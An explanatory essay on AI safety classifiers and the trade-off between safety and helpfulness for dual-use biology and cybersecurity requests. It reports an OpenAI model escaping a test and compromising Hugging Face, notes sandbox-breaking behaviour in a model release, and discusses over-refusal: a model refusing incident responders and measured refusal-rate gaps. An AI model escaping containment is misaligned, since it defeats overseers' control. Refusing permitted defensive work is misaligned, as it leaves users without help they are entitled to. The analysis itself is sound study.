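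Professional biologists have had to wait longer for access than security teams. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug development, and that it had enrolled the first participants in a separate programme with the US government. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), organisations could apply for access to Mythos through that programme by November, but the public version still blocked most biology research.

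### What filters cost

Anthropic enforces these limits on the public model mainly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made the classifiers too strict on biology at launch. They blocked almost all biology, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. The company knew this would frustrate honest users, but says the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers.

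When malicious requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are honest. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 1% of honest ones. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, then out of 100,000 requests the filter blocks 95 malicious ones and 999 honest ones, so about nine in ten blocks are false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on $H$ and on what happens after a block.

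Anthropic has reduced the number of blocks several times. It cut biology blocks by 85% in August by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retraining it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity filters intervened about 60% less often per session of its programming tool than with Fable 5. Pogorelec reports that in early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November, total blocks were about 55% lower than with Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If the successive reductions compound, the filters now block less than a fifth as much in both biology and cybersecurity as they did when Fable 5 launched. This is a rough estimate because Anthropic measured the changes on different mixtures of products.

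Part of the fall came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1, unlike Fable 5, to look for software flaws, so those requests stopped counting as dangerous. Anthropic says that the filters on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If so, much of the latest fall came from filters getting better at recognising harmless requests, and that part of the earlier loss of helpfulness was an artefact of a crude filter.

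Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives an unusually direct measure of how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. When a filter stopped Fable on a cybersecurity task, the older Claude Opus 4.8 did the work instead, so the 5-point gap is the loss that remains even with this fallback. Some of the gap could be chance, and a test with more biology or security tasks would probably show a larger one.

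Sending a blocked request to a weaker model is a partial answer that keeps some of the benefit and removes some of the harm. It also makes false alarms less damaging, so a developer can set a wider safety margin. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks.

Filters also use computing power, because another model has to read the text. As a rough guide, a filter with a twentieth of the main model's parameters adds about 5% to the computing for each token that both process. If requests and answers have separate filters, the computing for both is added. Filters can also reduce privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic required 30 days of data retention when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic later allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5.1 without retention and announced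 a system that keeps the data in storage the customer controls.

### Defenders who can't wait

Security teams object that these refusals hinder the wrong people. In August 2026, David Bianco of Cisco Talos, the technology company Cisco's security research group, named this problem in *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026). The penalty is the work an analyst has to do by hand whenever a model refuses to explain an exploit or unscramble malware. During an attack, the team may not have time for this.

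Bianco's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model escaped from a test and compromised Hugging Face's systems. When staff asked their usual commercial model to help investigate, it refused. They had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights and fewer restrictions, which delayed the response. Hugging Face's business includes hosting such models, and Bianco points out that most companies couldn't have switched so quickly.

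In terms of the decision rule, Bianco is saying that developers overestimate $H$ and underestimate $b$. An attacker can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did, so a refusal by a commercial model prevents little harm, while the defender may need the answer within minutes. This argument is good for tasks that open models already do well, but weaker for tasks that only the leading models can do, where a refusal does deny an attacker something. Bianco says that open models have closed *most* of the gap in reasoning, so the argument has to be judged task by task.

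Cisco also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells security products and would gain from models that refuse less security work. One of its executives had praised GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's May announcement of vetted access. The complaint could still be right, and Campbell and colleagues' study, which Bianco cites, supports it with evidence from older models. But the Hugging Face case is a single incident, so we can't infer from it how often refusals slow defenders down. If security teams recorded their own refusal rates, as Bianco advises, we would have the missing numbers. A vetted account would also address much of the complaint, if the team had obtained one before the attack.

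### Is some trade-off inevitable?

In October 2021, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued much more broadly that trade-offs between safety and capability are inevitable in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work). He compares them to a dial with "safer but less capable" at one end and the reverse at the other. Testing a system before release takes staff and computers away from building the next one. Requiring people to approve its plans slows it down. Giving it money and unrestricted internet access makes it more capable and more dangerous. Byrnes concludes that researchers shouldn't reject a safety method just because it involves a trade-off, and should ask how large the trade-off is and how to reduce it.

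A simple mathematical argument supports this view. The best policy from a restricted set can't beat the best policy from the full set, so a safety rule can never raise an assistant's maximum usefulness. The maximum stays the same if the most useful assistant already obeys the rule. We therefore can't use this argument to determine how steep a particular trade-off is, or whether a developer has reached the point where it begins. Byrnes accepts that some testing improves capability, since it shows developers what their system can do, but says the trade-off begins beyond that amount.

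Most of Byrnes's examples concern the time it takes to build a system or the powers that people give it, so they don't show that an assistant must refuse harmless questions. Dual-use requests are a better example of a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness in assistants, because the tradeoff remains even when the assistant makes no mistakes.

One critic of Byrnes objected that limiting how much companies must sacrifice for safety isn't all that matters. If companies are racing each other, outsiders also need to see what tradeoff each company has chosen, or nobody can enforce an agreement. Byrnes agreed and added the point, but still expected more companies to comply when safety requires little sacrifice. Vetted access makes each company's tradeoff harder to see, because an outsider who tests the public model learns little about what approved customers can do.

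Another response is to deny the conflict by defining helpfulness to include harmlessness, as Askell and colleagues do. This works well when the assistant knows what the user wants, or when the user is the one at risk. Someone who asks for a crash diet, for example, isn't well served by a dangerous one.

Defining helpfulness as total benefit minus total harm only renames the conflict when honest and malicious people send the same words. Suppose a share $p$ of users are malicious, each honest user gains $b$ from an answer, and each malicious user causes harm $H$. Answering everyone then scores $(1-p)b - pH$ per user. If $p$ is 0.001, $H$ is 5,000 and $b$ is below 5, the assistant scores highest by refusing everyone. The 999 honest users in every 1,000 still get no help, and a single score would hide that loss. Scoring helpfulness and harm separately makes it easier to see how much of the loss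 verification or a partial answer would recover.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a compromise that keeps helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness separate but lets their order of priority change with the setting. Harmlessness might come first in a school and helpfulness first in creative writing, and experts might get franker answers than the public. This fits the decision rule, since $p$, $b$ and $H$ all vary between settings. An order of priority is too coarse for the hardest cases, though. Putting harmlessness first doesn't determine how many honest users an assistant should disappoint to prevent one attack, whether 1,000 or a million. Huang and colleagues leave quantifying the priorities to later work.

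### Who sets the exchange rate

Those numbers depend partly on values. Researchers can estimate how many people an attack might hurt and how many hours a good answer saves, but they can't determine by experiment how many saved hours make up for one injury. Any policy on dual-use requests makes that trade-off, at least implicitly.

Tests of existing models suggest that refusal rates differ between developers and that some of these rates are accidental. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from four companies on more than 300,000 requests written to set two values against each other. On over 220,000 of these requests, at least two models behaved in meaningfully different ways. Claude models refused potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as the others, though they usually explained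 why and suggested alternatives. OpenAI's o3 refused without explanation most often. All the models became more cautious when a request involved a risk of child grooming, so the companies agree about some harms.

The researchers also tested five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. They found that the instruction to "assume best intentions" often contradicted the safety rules. When a request was risky but might have a legitimate use in research, the document didn't specify which principle should take priority, and the models seemed to take arbitrary positions between the two. In the cases where the 12 models disagreed most, all five OpenAI models broke the Model Spec together 5 to 13 times as often as in other cases. The three AI judges also often disagreed about whether an answer complied.

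Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to cause conflict, so the results don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. They took the values from conversations with Claude and relied mainly on Claude models as judges, which may have affected the comparison between companies. The models also differ in much more than the values their developers chose. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around faithfulness to what people intend, within firm boundaries that the company sets. But an assistant still has to act when it can't tell what a user intends.

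Anthropic was unusually open in August when it wrote that it had accepted many false alarms in biology because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Under the decision rule, if one biology request in a million came from somebody trying to build a weapon, blocking every biology request would be right only if that person's use of the answers did more harm than about a million honest answers did good. Many people would accept that figure for a weapon that could start an epidemic, but almost nobody would for a question about a blood test, and Anthropic has since let most such questions through. Because a blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model, the comparison should include only the extra good and extra harm that the stronger model would have done.
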